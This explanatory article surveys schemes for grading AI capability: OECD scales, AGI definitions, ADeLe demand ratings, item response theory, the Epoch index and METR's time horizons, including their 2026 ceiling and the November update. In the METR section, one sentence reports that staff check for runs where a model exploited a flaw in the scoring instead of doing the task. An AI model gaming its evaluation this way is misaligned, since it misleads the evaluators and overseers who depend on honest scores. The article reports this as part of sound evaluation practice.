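In June 2025, the OECD published nine scales of AI capability with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and an AI at level 5 reproduces every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The language scale, for example, runs from keyword search at level 1, through essay scoring at level 3, to critical thinking, lifelong learning and a command of tone and humour at level 5.

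A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where suitable ones existed and their own judgement elsewhere. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* gives these placings for the best systems of November 2024:

| Domain | Level | What kept systems from the next level |
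|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Weak analytical reasoning, invented facts |
| Creativity | 3 | No intentions or self-assessment |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | No gradual learning from interaction with the world |
| Vision | 3 | Large changes in lighting or in the objects |
| Social interaction | 2 | Limited social perception, no sense of identity (language models) |
| Problem solving | 2 | Unreliable on problems stated in everyday language |
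| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Difficulty judging their own knowledge |
| Manipulation | 2 | Cluttered and changing surroundings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Tasks with several steps, work alongside people |

These placings are now two years old. According to the OECD's *From PISA to AI*, they don't cover reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which were left for the next edition. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

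The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with its ratings, and its rules leave room for disagreement. According to the overview, a system must reliably have "most aspects" of a level. According to the methodology chapter, a rating covers all aspects up to that level, though any one system may lack some. The OECD rated language models at level 3 for language because they had most of that level's features. Requiring all of them would probably have put the models at level 2. The scales also treat false statements by language models inconsistently. The knowledge scale places a solution to this problem at level 5, while the metacognition scale places critical evaluation of knowledge at level 3.

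Very different systems can also share a level. GPT-4o, a language model with a strong memory for conversations but no body, got level 2 for social interaction. So did Sony's AIBO, a robot dog with a basic identity but weaker problem-solving.

Such details matter because an error in a placing would carry over into estimates that use it. *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026) compares the placings with the requirements of occupations to assess how AI may affect work over the next five to ten years. By this measure, AI is closest to the requirements of routine administrative work and furthest from those of jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility.

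### Placing systems by tests

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, rely on specified tasks instead of a panel's overall impression. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". People are the only existing example of general intelligence, they reason, so a test for it should start from what psychologists know about people. They use Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists derived from over a century of statistical work on test results. Ten domains count for 10% each:

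| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

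Each domain divides into narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and reasoning about other people's beliefs, and half marks for induction. It got no marks for adaptation, which includes a card-sorting task where the test-taker must work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Both models scored zero for storing long-term memories, such as the ending of a story draft that a user showed them the day before. The project's website lists scores for these two models only.

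The total is a share of the available points, not a percentile, and it depends on how abilities are grouped into domains. If general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted as one domain, GPT-5's total would fall from 57% to 47% and GPT-4's from 27% to 19%. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weightings could be reasonable. They also warn that a system with a high total can still have a crippling weakness, and recommend publishing the score for each domain alongside the total.

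In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) object that existing benchmarks, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Their framework, also from Google DeepMind, lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

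The evaluation then has three stages:

1. The system takes a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no system has trained on them, and an independent party should audit them and the results.
2. A large, demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education takes the same tasks, with the same instructions and access to tools.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms. The ten percentages form a capability profile, which is a list of separate levels, one for each kind of capability.

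This is the most complete procedure of the four, but Burnell and colleagues illustrate it only with hypothetical systems. They think existing benchmarks are inadequate for it, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academics on new ones.

The European Union has a more immediate need for a test, because its AI Act places duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models". The Act defines these partly by their "significant generality" and their ability to perform a wide range of tasks competently. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure this. The study was for the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, but does not represent the Commission's position.

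Burden and colleagues start from 14 cognitive abilities and reduce them to four domains to keep testing affordable:

- attention and search
- comprehension and compositional expression
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction
- quantitative and logical reasoning

Their method works item by item, using the demand ratings that Zhou and colleagues developed along with scores for how difficult each item is for people. An evaluator can then see whether a model fails only on items that most people find hard or also on easy ones.

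The domain scores still have to be combined into one verdict, which can depend on the choice of average. Suppose a model scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth. Its arithmetic mean is 0.70, its geometric mean 0.52 and its harmonic mean 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it would count as general-purpose under the arithmetic and geometric means but not the harmonic mean. Burden and colleagues compare such options but leave the choice of average and threshold to regulators, and think regulators should revise that choice over time.

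### One system under two baselines

A human baseline is the results of a defined group of people on the same tasks as an AI system, used for comparison. Suppose a program that finds errors in company accounts scores 70 out of 100 on a test, and two groups of people take the same test. If each group's scores follow a normal distribution, the program's percentile within that group is Φ((70 − the group's mean) / the group's standard deviation), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value.

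| Comparison group | Mean | Standard deviation | Program's percentile | Level of AGI scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults with upper secondary education | 40 | 15 | 98th | 3 Expert |
| Qualified accountants | 75 | 10 | 31st | 1 Emerging |

The program is the same in both rows, but its level drops by two when it is compared with accountants instead of the general public. Both comparisons are reasonable, because comparing it with the general public shows whether it could help someone with no training, and comparing it with accountants shows whether a firm could use it in place of one.

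Burnell and colleagues prefer a general sample to capture the full range of human ability. They require an upper secondary education because real tasks draw on knowledge and skills that people usually develop through schooling. Morris and colleagues prefer skilled adults, which prevents a system from earning a high level by beating people who never learned the task. But they do not apply their rule consistently. They rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw. Under their rule, it should be compared with people who can draw well, and it might not have reached the 90th percentile among them.

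The OECD's scales have the same problem. The OECD acknowledges that some of them compare AI with average people and others with experts, and lists this among the things to fix.

High levels also need large samples. In a group of 100 people, the 99th percentile depends on one or two individuals. No sample can show that a system outperforms everyone, as level 5 requires. If one person in a hundred could beat a system, a random sample of 300 would include no such person about 5% of the time. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their highest example partly because the uncertainty around a sample's maximum is hard to quantify. The OECD criticises the phrase "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and difficult to measure, though its own level 5, which covers all aspects of a human ability, is not much easier to test.

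Once a system outperforms all people, comparing it with them provides no further information. Morris and colleagues place the chess programs AlphaZero and Stockfish at level 5, and a percentile among humans cannot show which is stronger. Some abilities have no human baseline. Burnell and colleagues give the example of perception by lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and expect that later versions of their framework will have to deal with such cases.

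### What "most tasks" means

Even with an agreed baseline, a general level depends on q, the share of tasks a system must pass, and T, the set of tasks. Suppose a system reaches the median of skilled adults on 70 tasks out of 100. It is Competent AGI if "most" means more than half, but still Emerging if "most" means 90%. If testers add 50 tasks that it cannot do, its share falls to 47% and it misses the Competent level under either definition.

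Morris and colleagues leave both questions open. They expect the required share to be very high but below 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also point out that it is easier to show that a system falls short than that it qualifies, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. If testers keep adding tasks and the system keeps passing, any remaining failures will eventually be too unusual to matter in practice. This is a sensible way to extend a benchmark, but two organisations that start with different lists of tasks could still reach different conclusions.

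Combining many comparisons also produces a standard that few people would meet. Levels of AGI compares a system with adults skilled at each task, so it might be compared with accountants on one test and translators on the next. A Competent AGI would have to match the median specialist in most fields, so it would have a far wider range of skills than an ordinary competent adult.

The 2026 framework avoids this by using one sample throughout, but a milder version of the problem remains. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median in all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share would be larger, but still less than half unless everyone ranked the same way in every faculty.

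Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to capture what educated individuals can often do, not the combined knowledge of all educated people. But they concede that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every dimension tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

### Whether tests made for people suit machines

A language model's high score on a human intelligence test may be as hard to interpret as a dog's score of zero. Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory groups abilities by how people's test results correlate. Because someone who does well on one memory task tends to do well on related ones, a psychologist can estimate a broad ability from a short test. Results on the same tasks may not correlate in machines.

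In one of the working-memory tasks in *A Definition of AGI*, the test-taker extends a short list of numbers and then reverses it. A person who hears the list has to remember it, but a language model still has the numbers in its input when it answers, which is more like reading them off a page. The model's success may therefore show that it can follow the instructions without showing much about its memory.

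Hendrycks and colleagues note that models can use a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. For example, users can make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by putting an entire codebase into its input, but this takes a lot of computation and does not extend to weeks of accumulated work. They therefore test narrow abilities separately. As another safeguard, they specify tasks instead of fixed sets of questions. Solving the published examples does not prove that a model has solved the task, and they say testers should rephrase questions in case a company has trained its model on them.

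That flexibility makes the tests harder to game but the scores less reproducible. People are supposed to grade systems themselves using the descriptions and examples. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

Morris and colleagues are more cautious about borrowing from psychology. They say researchers should check whether each human test suits computing systems before using it, and they favour tasks that people value outside the laboratory, even if these are hard to score. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing each faculty in several formats, so that a quirk of one format does not decide the result. They also note that internet access would turn a test of memory for historical events into a test of search.

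None of these measures shows that a human-based level predicts success at practical work. Burnell and colleagues think there are good theoretical reasons to expect a connection, but they say researchers still have to demonstrate it. They expect, for example, that a system that plans badly will struggle with long tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their score as a direct predictor of automation.

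### How testable the definitions are

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared several definitions of AGI by how well they could settle a public dispute about whether a system qualifies. The ratings were low, partial or high on five criteria. Two of the definitions are the ones from Morris and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues:

| Criterion | Levels of AGI | A Definition of AGI |
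|---|---|---|
| Competent assessors could agree on the result of a test | Partial | High |
| Breadth across different domains is part of the definition | High | High |
| The definition says whether a system must set its own goals | High | Partial |
| The standard of comparison is precise | Partial | High |
| The same rule gives comparable results over time | Partial | Partial |

*Levels of AGI* got a partial rating for testability because it describes what a benchmark should be like without supplying one. It did better on goals because it grades autonomy on a separate scale. *A Definition of AGI* got a high rating for testability because it draws on a century of test construction. That seems generous, since the paper predicts that graders will differ, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that a test standardised on people may not measure the same thing in machines. Aguilera Briones also chose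 the definitions and assigned all the ratings alone, and nobody has yet checked whether other assessors would agree.

Another argument in the same paper, which does not depend on the ratings, concerns the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim can succeed if AGI means better results on some chosen set of tasks and people accept that set as broad enough. *A Definition of AGI* also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but requires a system to match that adult in every domain. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but its zero for long-term memory storage is enough for it to fail that definition.

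## Levels set by how demanding a task is

A percentile shows how many people a system outperforms, but not which tasks it can do. In other schemes, the evaluator grades each task by how demanding it is, regardless of how any AI system does on it, and then finds the grade at which a particular system begins to fail. The maze program's limit of 20 squares on a side is such a grade, with maze size as the demand.

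Mazes are an easy case because anyone can count squares, but a chemistry question and a contract law question have no obvious common unit of difficulty. Researchers have mainly tried two ways to compare such tasks: written descriptions of how much of a skill a task requires, and the time a skilled person needs to finish it.

### Rating tasks with rubrics

Zhou and colleagues used written descriptions. Their method, ADeLe (for "annotated demand levels"), rates every test item on 18 scales. Eleven cover cognitive capabilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds. Five cover areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday customs. The last two cover features that make an item harder without calling for any particular skill:

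- Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared in textbooks, on websites or in other tests. A model may get a common item right just because it has memorised it.
- Volume rises with the logarithm of the time a fully competent person would need. Ten simple additions marked as a single item give ten chances to slip, but they need no more skill at arithmetic than one addition.

A separate number, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong. For a multiple-choice question with four options, it is 75%.

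Each of the 18 rubrics describes levels from 0, where an item makes no demand of that kind, to "5+", and gives three example items for each level. In one well-known puzzle, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. To work out where Sally will look, the test-taker has to realise that she still believes the marble is in the basket. This item might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle that begins "if all A are B" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for modelling other minds.

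GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. This produced 289,944 ratings, far more than people could have made at a reasonable cost. The human raters had checked only a sample, so nearly all the demand levels come from GPT-4o alone.

The ratings show what a benchmark measures even before any system takes it. Most of the 20 benchmarks made no demands on spatial reasoning or on modelling other minds. Several that supposedly targeted a single domain also made high demands on other skills, so a model could fail them for lack of those skills. Others had too few easy or too few hard items to show where a model's limit lay.

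### From test results to levels

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models on these items. They illustrate the next steps with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a model from Meta, and its knowledge of the natural sciences:

1. Keep only the items on which no other demand has a higher rating than natural science. This leaves 3,785 of the 16,108.
2. Calculate the share of these items that the model gets right at each demand level.
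3. Fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to those shares.
4. Find the demand level at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the model's "ability" on the scale, and for Llama it is 4.3.

The curve has the form

P(success at level d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(a − d))),

where a is the ability and k sets how steeply success falls as demand rises. With a = 4.3 and an illustrative k of 0.6, the model would succeed on 69% of items at level 3 and 40% at level 5.

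Llama got 62% of the selected items right. If an evaluator repeated each of the 699 items at level 5 another 500 times, that percentage would fall below 40%. The ability would still be 4.3, because the share of correct answers at each level would not change. ADeLe therefore gives knowledge of science a scale of difficulty, as size does for mazes, and separates the capability from the mix of items in a test.

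A model with an ability of 4.3 has an even chance of solving a task at level 4.3 and better odds at lower levels. Psychologists have long used 50% as the cut-off, but a buyer might want a stricter one. With the same illustrative k, the level at which the model succeeds 90% of the time would be only 0.6. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability requires reliable success, and an even chance is not reliable, so a level defined at 50% is better seen as the middle of a model's range than as the limit of what it can do reliably.

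### Comparing a system with a task

Repeating the procedure for all 18 scales produces a capability profile. Zhou and colleagues give a simplified example with four numbers, in which a system has abilities of (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands of (0, 4, 1, 0). The names in this table are only for illustration:

| Capability | System's ability | Task's demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial reasoning | 1 | 0 | +1 |
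| Logical reasoning | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Knowledge of natural science | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Verbal expression | 2 | 0 | +2 |

The system will probably fail, because the task needs much more logical reasoning than the system has. Comparing averages would suggest the opposite, since the system's mean ability is 2.25 and the task's mean demand is 1.25. The profile also shows that more scientific knowledge would make no difference, but that the system might succeed if it reasoned better or if the task's logic were simpler.

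A comparison of a task's demands with a system's abilities is less clear when several demands are close to the system's limits. Suppose a task has demands of (1, 2, 4, 2), equal to the system's abilities. The system has an even chance of meeting each demand on its own. If those chances were independent, its chance of meeting all four would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. But the ability estimates come from test items on which one demand dominates, so they don't show how demands combine.

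### How well the demand levels predict success

To predict results on individual items, Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a separate statistical predictor for each model. Each predictor uses an item's 18 demand levels and its unguessability to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly. They compared these predictors with others that used the item's text, including fine-tuned language models.

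On new items from familiar tasks, the predictor that used demand levels separated successes from failures about as well as the best alternative. Its probabilities were considerably better calibrated, so when it gave a 70% chance of success, the model succeeded closer to 70% of the time. On tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, it clearly beat the alternatives. A likely reason is that a predictor trained on text can pick up quirks of wording that go with difficulty in one benchmark but not in another, while a rating for logical reasoning means the same thing in both.

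This is direct evidence for the fourth requirement, predicting results on new tasks. The schemes in the previous sections lack such evidence. But it supports the ratings of items more than the levels of systems, because the predictors are trained on each model's record on rated items and don't require its ability scores, such as its 4.3 for natural science. The items were also all text from existing benchmarks, so the result doesn't show how well the ratings would predict success at work that involves tools, other people or several days of effort.

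The ability scores help explain differences between models. Scores for knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to reason at length before answering did better in logical and quantitative reasoning, in learning and abstraction, and, more surprisingly, in modelling other minds.

Any set of test items has a highest level, although the scales have no upper limit. When a model succeeds on most items at level 5, its success rate stays above 50% throughout the data, so its ability has to be estimated by extrapolation. Zhou and colleagues expect evaluators to add items at levels 7 or 8 as models improve, and note that this should hardly affect the scores of older models, which would fail the new items anyway.

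### Whether the scales have meaningful ratios

The curves can also be used to test the claim that the demand levels form a ratio scale. According to that claim, doubling an item's level halves the log-odds of a correct answer. On the logistic curve, the log-odds are k(a − d). For Llama, they are 2.3k at level 2 and 0.3k at level 4, so doubling the demand cuts them by 87% rather than 50%.

If the halving rule applied to a single model's curve, it would also conflict with the definition of ability. When a model is more likely than not to succeed, the logarithm of its odds is positive, and it stays positive however many times it is halved. A model that usually succeeded at level 3 would therefore usually succeed at levels 6, 12 and 24. Its curve would never cross 50%, so it would have no ability score.

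The logistic curve assumes an interval scale, on which each extra level lowers the logarithm of the odds by the same amount, k. This assumption needs evidence, because the ratings are ordered descriptions with whole numbers attached. Numbering the top level 7 instead of 5 would have changed where the fitted curve crossed 50%.

### Item response theory

ADeLe fixes the difficulty of an item before any of the tested systems attempts it. Item response theory instead estimates it from their answers, together with their abilities. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, is

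log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b,

where P is the probability that a system answers an item correctly, θ is the system's ability and b is the item's difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. When ability is one unit higher, P is 73%, and when it is two units lower, P is 12%. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a "discrimination" number for each item, which is high when the item separates strong systems from weak ones sharply.

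The evaluator looks for the abilities and difficulties that make the observed answers most probable. The predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty, θ − b, so adding 10 to every ability and difficulty would leave them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and the scores form an interval scale at best.

The scores can also depend on which other systems take the tests. Suppose system X takes only an arithmetic test, system Y takes only a spelling test, and each gets half the questions right. If the questions within each test are equally hard, X's ability equals the difficulty of the arithmetic and Y's equals the difficulty of the spelling. To compare X with Y, the evaluator needs other systems that took both tests.

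| Other systems in the pool | Arithmetic difficulty (= X's ability) | Spelling difficulty (= Y's ability) | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor at arithmetic | 2 | 0 | X |
| Mostly good at arithmetic | −1 | 0 | Y |

The order of X and Y has reversed, although neither has changed. If a single ability explained every system's results, changing the pool would affect only the precision of the estimates. The order can reverse because systems have different strengths, so one dimension may not be enough.

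Zhou and colleagues argue that measuring ability independently of which others are tested matters more for AI than for people. A sample of people taken this year is much like one taken last year, but the pool of language models changes within months. Statistical studies of the main factors behind language models' scores found different factors when the set of models changed. ADeLe instead calculates a model's ability from that model's results alone.

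### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, developed it at the research organisation Epoch AI because single benchmarks quickly stop being informative. Two models of different ability may both score 0% on a benchmark, or both score 100%. The benchmark can separate only the models in between, and models now pass through that range fast.

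The index joins many benchmarks into one scale. In outline, the expected score of model m on benchmark b is

σ(α(b) × (C(m) − D(b))), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability score, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. An invented example with α = 1 shows how the joining works:

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
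| A | 40% | 1% |
| B | 90% | 10% |
| C | 99% | 60% |

On the easy benchmark, A scores 40% and B scores 90%, which the formula converts to a gap of 2.6 units of capability. On the hard benchmark, B scores 10% and C scores 60%, which is also a gap of 2.6 units. C is therefore 5.2 units above A, although neither benchmark has both A and C in its informative range.

This makes it possible to follow progress over a much longer period than any single benchmark covers, but the numbers have no meaning outside the index. A model 5.2 units above another is ahead, but the figure alone does not identify a task that only the higher-scoring model can do. The problem of X and Y can also arise here, because developers don't run every model on every benchmark. New models can then change the estimated difficulty of benchmarks, and so the scores of older models.

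### METR's time horizon

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how demanding a task is by the time a skilled person takes to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The horizon does not measure how long the model works, and models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

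For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that take a person anywhere from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. Every task has a clear goal and a program that checks the result. METR times professionals with about five years' experience on average as they attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times in a harness that METR chose for it after trials on a small, separate set of tasks. Staff also check for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task.

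METR fits a logistic curve for each model separately. METR gives the formula as σ(β(log h − log t)), which simplifies to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and β sets the steepness. A model with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 1 would succeed on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. The horizon for any other success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β). For p = 80%, this model's horizon is a quarter of two hours, or 30 minutes.

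The choice of success rate can change which of two models ranks higher. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of four hours and a β of 0.5, while model B has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 1. A is ahead at 50%, but at 80% its horizon is 15 minutes and B's is 30 minutes. METR's researchers found that giving every model the same β predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting a separate β for each. With a shared β, the models rank in the same order at every success rate.

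METR's time horizon and ADeLe's "volume" scale both use human time, but they treat bundled tasks differently. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could split the work. The parts of its long tasks have to depend on one another, as in debugging a complex system where each repair uncovers another fault.

Time is a familiar unit, but like the percentiles in the previous section, the level depends on which people METR uses as its baseline. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human testers are a very small and biased sample. METR itself thinks its times are probably too long for people who do similar work every day, since its testers start without knowing the project. A "two-hour task" is therefore one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours.

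### Tasks that a model always passes or always fails

Two models can both have a time horizon of two hours, meaning that they succeed on two-hour tasks 50% of the time, but differ in how their successes are spread across those tasks. One might have an even chance at every two-hour task, while the other always passes half of them and never passes the rest. If a user can recognise a correct result and lets each model try a task five times, the first will succeed on 97% of the tasks and the second on only 50%.

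Real models fall between these extremes. According to METR, GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found the same pattern in data for 26 models. When a model attempted the same task several times, all the attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. If each attempt had succeeded or failed independently with the probability given by the curve, this would have happened in about 60% of cases. A model's result therefore depends heavily on something about the task besides its length. Unlike a time horizon, ADeLe's profiles can at least suggest what that is, such as an unusual demand for spatial reasoning.

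### Equal multiples of time are not equal steps

A four-hour task is twice as long as a two-hour one, but it does not follow that a model with a four-hour horizon is twice as capable, or even that each doubling is an equal advance. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line with a flexible curve f that every model shares:

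log(P / (1 − P)) = α − β × f(log₂ t),

where α is the model's ability. They also fitted a fuller version, based on item response theory, that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. On 12 measures of how well the predictions fit tasks left out of the fitting, both versions did better than the straight line, though many of the differences were small.

The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks in this suite are hardly more difficult for AI models than three-minute ones. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

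Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the abilities α directly, after choosing a unit and a zero point to make them comparable with METR's figures. The abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's estimates may therefore be a good measure of general ability on this set of tasks, but a less good measure of the length of task a model can do.

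Levels based on human time also work only if the time a task takes people predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. This time predicts success well overall on METR's software tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a low correlation when it tried the same approach on tasks about understanding videos. They suggest that something other than time may be the best measure of how demanding a task is for robots.

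### The ceiling in 2026

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, the strongest models were far from the end of the scale, but they approached it within a year. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates as about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in late 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The 95% confidence interval for the last estimate was about 5 to 66 hours.

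The interval was so wide because an evaluator can only locate a model's limit with tasks on both sides of it. If a program solves every maze in a test, and the largest maze is 20 squares on a side, the program's limit could be 21 squares or 2,000. METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest it had. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) adds that METR had fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that more of the human completion times for the long tasks were guesses. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the figure of 12 hours literally.

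In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The scale can extend further, since tasks can take weeks or years, but METR could no longer place the strongest models on it with any precision. Such a result still shows that a model can handle the shorter tasks.

### How modelling choices move the estimates

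Near the ceiling, the estimates also became sensitive to decisions about the analysis. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then tested other reasonable choices. These are some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | 9 hours |
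| Only tasks that are not public | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, better results on short tasks lower the 50% horizon, which seems paradoxical. A steep logistic curve implies that a model will almost never fail very easy tasks. If the model does fail a few, the fitted curve has to be shallower, so it stays above 50% up to longer task lengths. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon, however, nearly doubles, from a little over an hour to more than two hours.

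Most of the drop in the third row comes from five public tasks in machine-learning research on which Opus 4.6 did very well, so a handful of tasks can change the estimate by hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the good results are probably genuine.

The last row concerns the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length. The 29% of tasks without usable human times have estimated lengths instead, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, because some of them are long partly by chance. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR considers its correction very uncertain, and could not rule out any reduction in those horizons between 0% and 60%.

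Nearly all these variations stayed within the published confidence intervals, which were already very wide. METR thinks the choice of tasks matters more than the choice of analysis. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January and re-estimated 14 models, most of the new figures fell within the old intervals. But METR acknowledges that changing the tasks without a strict rule for selecting them slightly changes what it is estimating. A time horizon depends on which tasks METR includes but, unlike an Epoch score, not on which other models are tested.

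The trend in time horizons is more robust to errors in the human times than the individual horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The trend can survive such errors because, if every task really takes twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the rate of growth stays the same. The trend could be distorted if METR tended to use stronger testers on the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

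### The November 2026 update

METR revised its measurements on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, some requiring judgement, on which models did worse than at coding. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also adds an index, the MCI, alongside the time horizon, with its own modelling method.

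Longer tasks are the obvious way to raise the ceiling, since even the strongest models can fail them, but they are also the hardest to grade. Few people will spend several weeks on a timed test, so the evaluator has to rely more on estimates of human time, which are noisier than measured times. Open-ended tasks also make it harder to meet the second requirement, agreement between assessors, which METR's earlier suite largely met by having a program mark every result.

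Extending the scale to longer tasks may also make it less even. A month before the update, Nguyen and Fithian warned that beyond the present range, difficulty for AI might not keep rising with the time a task takes humans. It could level off between a day and a week, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that got past that stretch would seem to improve greatly while hardly improving, and a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

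## Levels set by what a system brings about

On one view, capability levels should describe what happens once people use a system. A minister or a company director mostly wants to know about these effects, whereas a time horizon of 12 hours describes the model. Governments have to prepare for lost jobs, new weapons or faster research, and a test score matters to them only as a clue to such things. Levels based on effects also take in factors that tests tend to leave out, such as price. If two models do equally well on every task but one costs a hundred times as much to run, few companies will use the expensive one, so it will change much less.

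An evaluator can measure an effect without knowing which skills produce it. Nobody has a complete list of what good research requires, but a company can at least try to tell whether its research is going faster.

### Levels by research speed-up

*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, a post on LessWrong, proposes grading AI by how much it speeds up the labour of AI research and development (R&D). The author is mainly concerned about AI that can greatly accelerate research in general. AI research matters most because faster progress there could quickly lead to much more capable systems.

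By the post's definition, an AI speeds up research labour Y times if it is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having its employees run Y times faster. Several conditions make this more exact:

- The company spends as much on running the AI as it does on salaries.
- The comparison is with employees who have only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023.
- The company uses the AI widely and has had a reasonable time, such as six months, to fit it into its work.
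- Research on hardware doesn't count.

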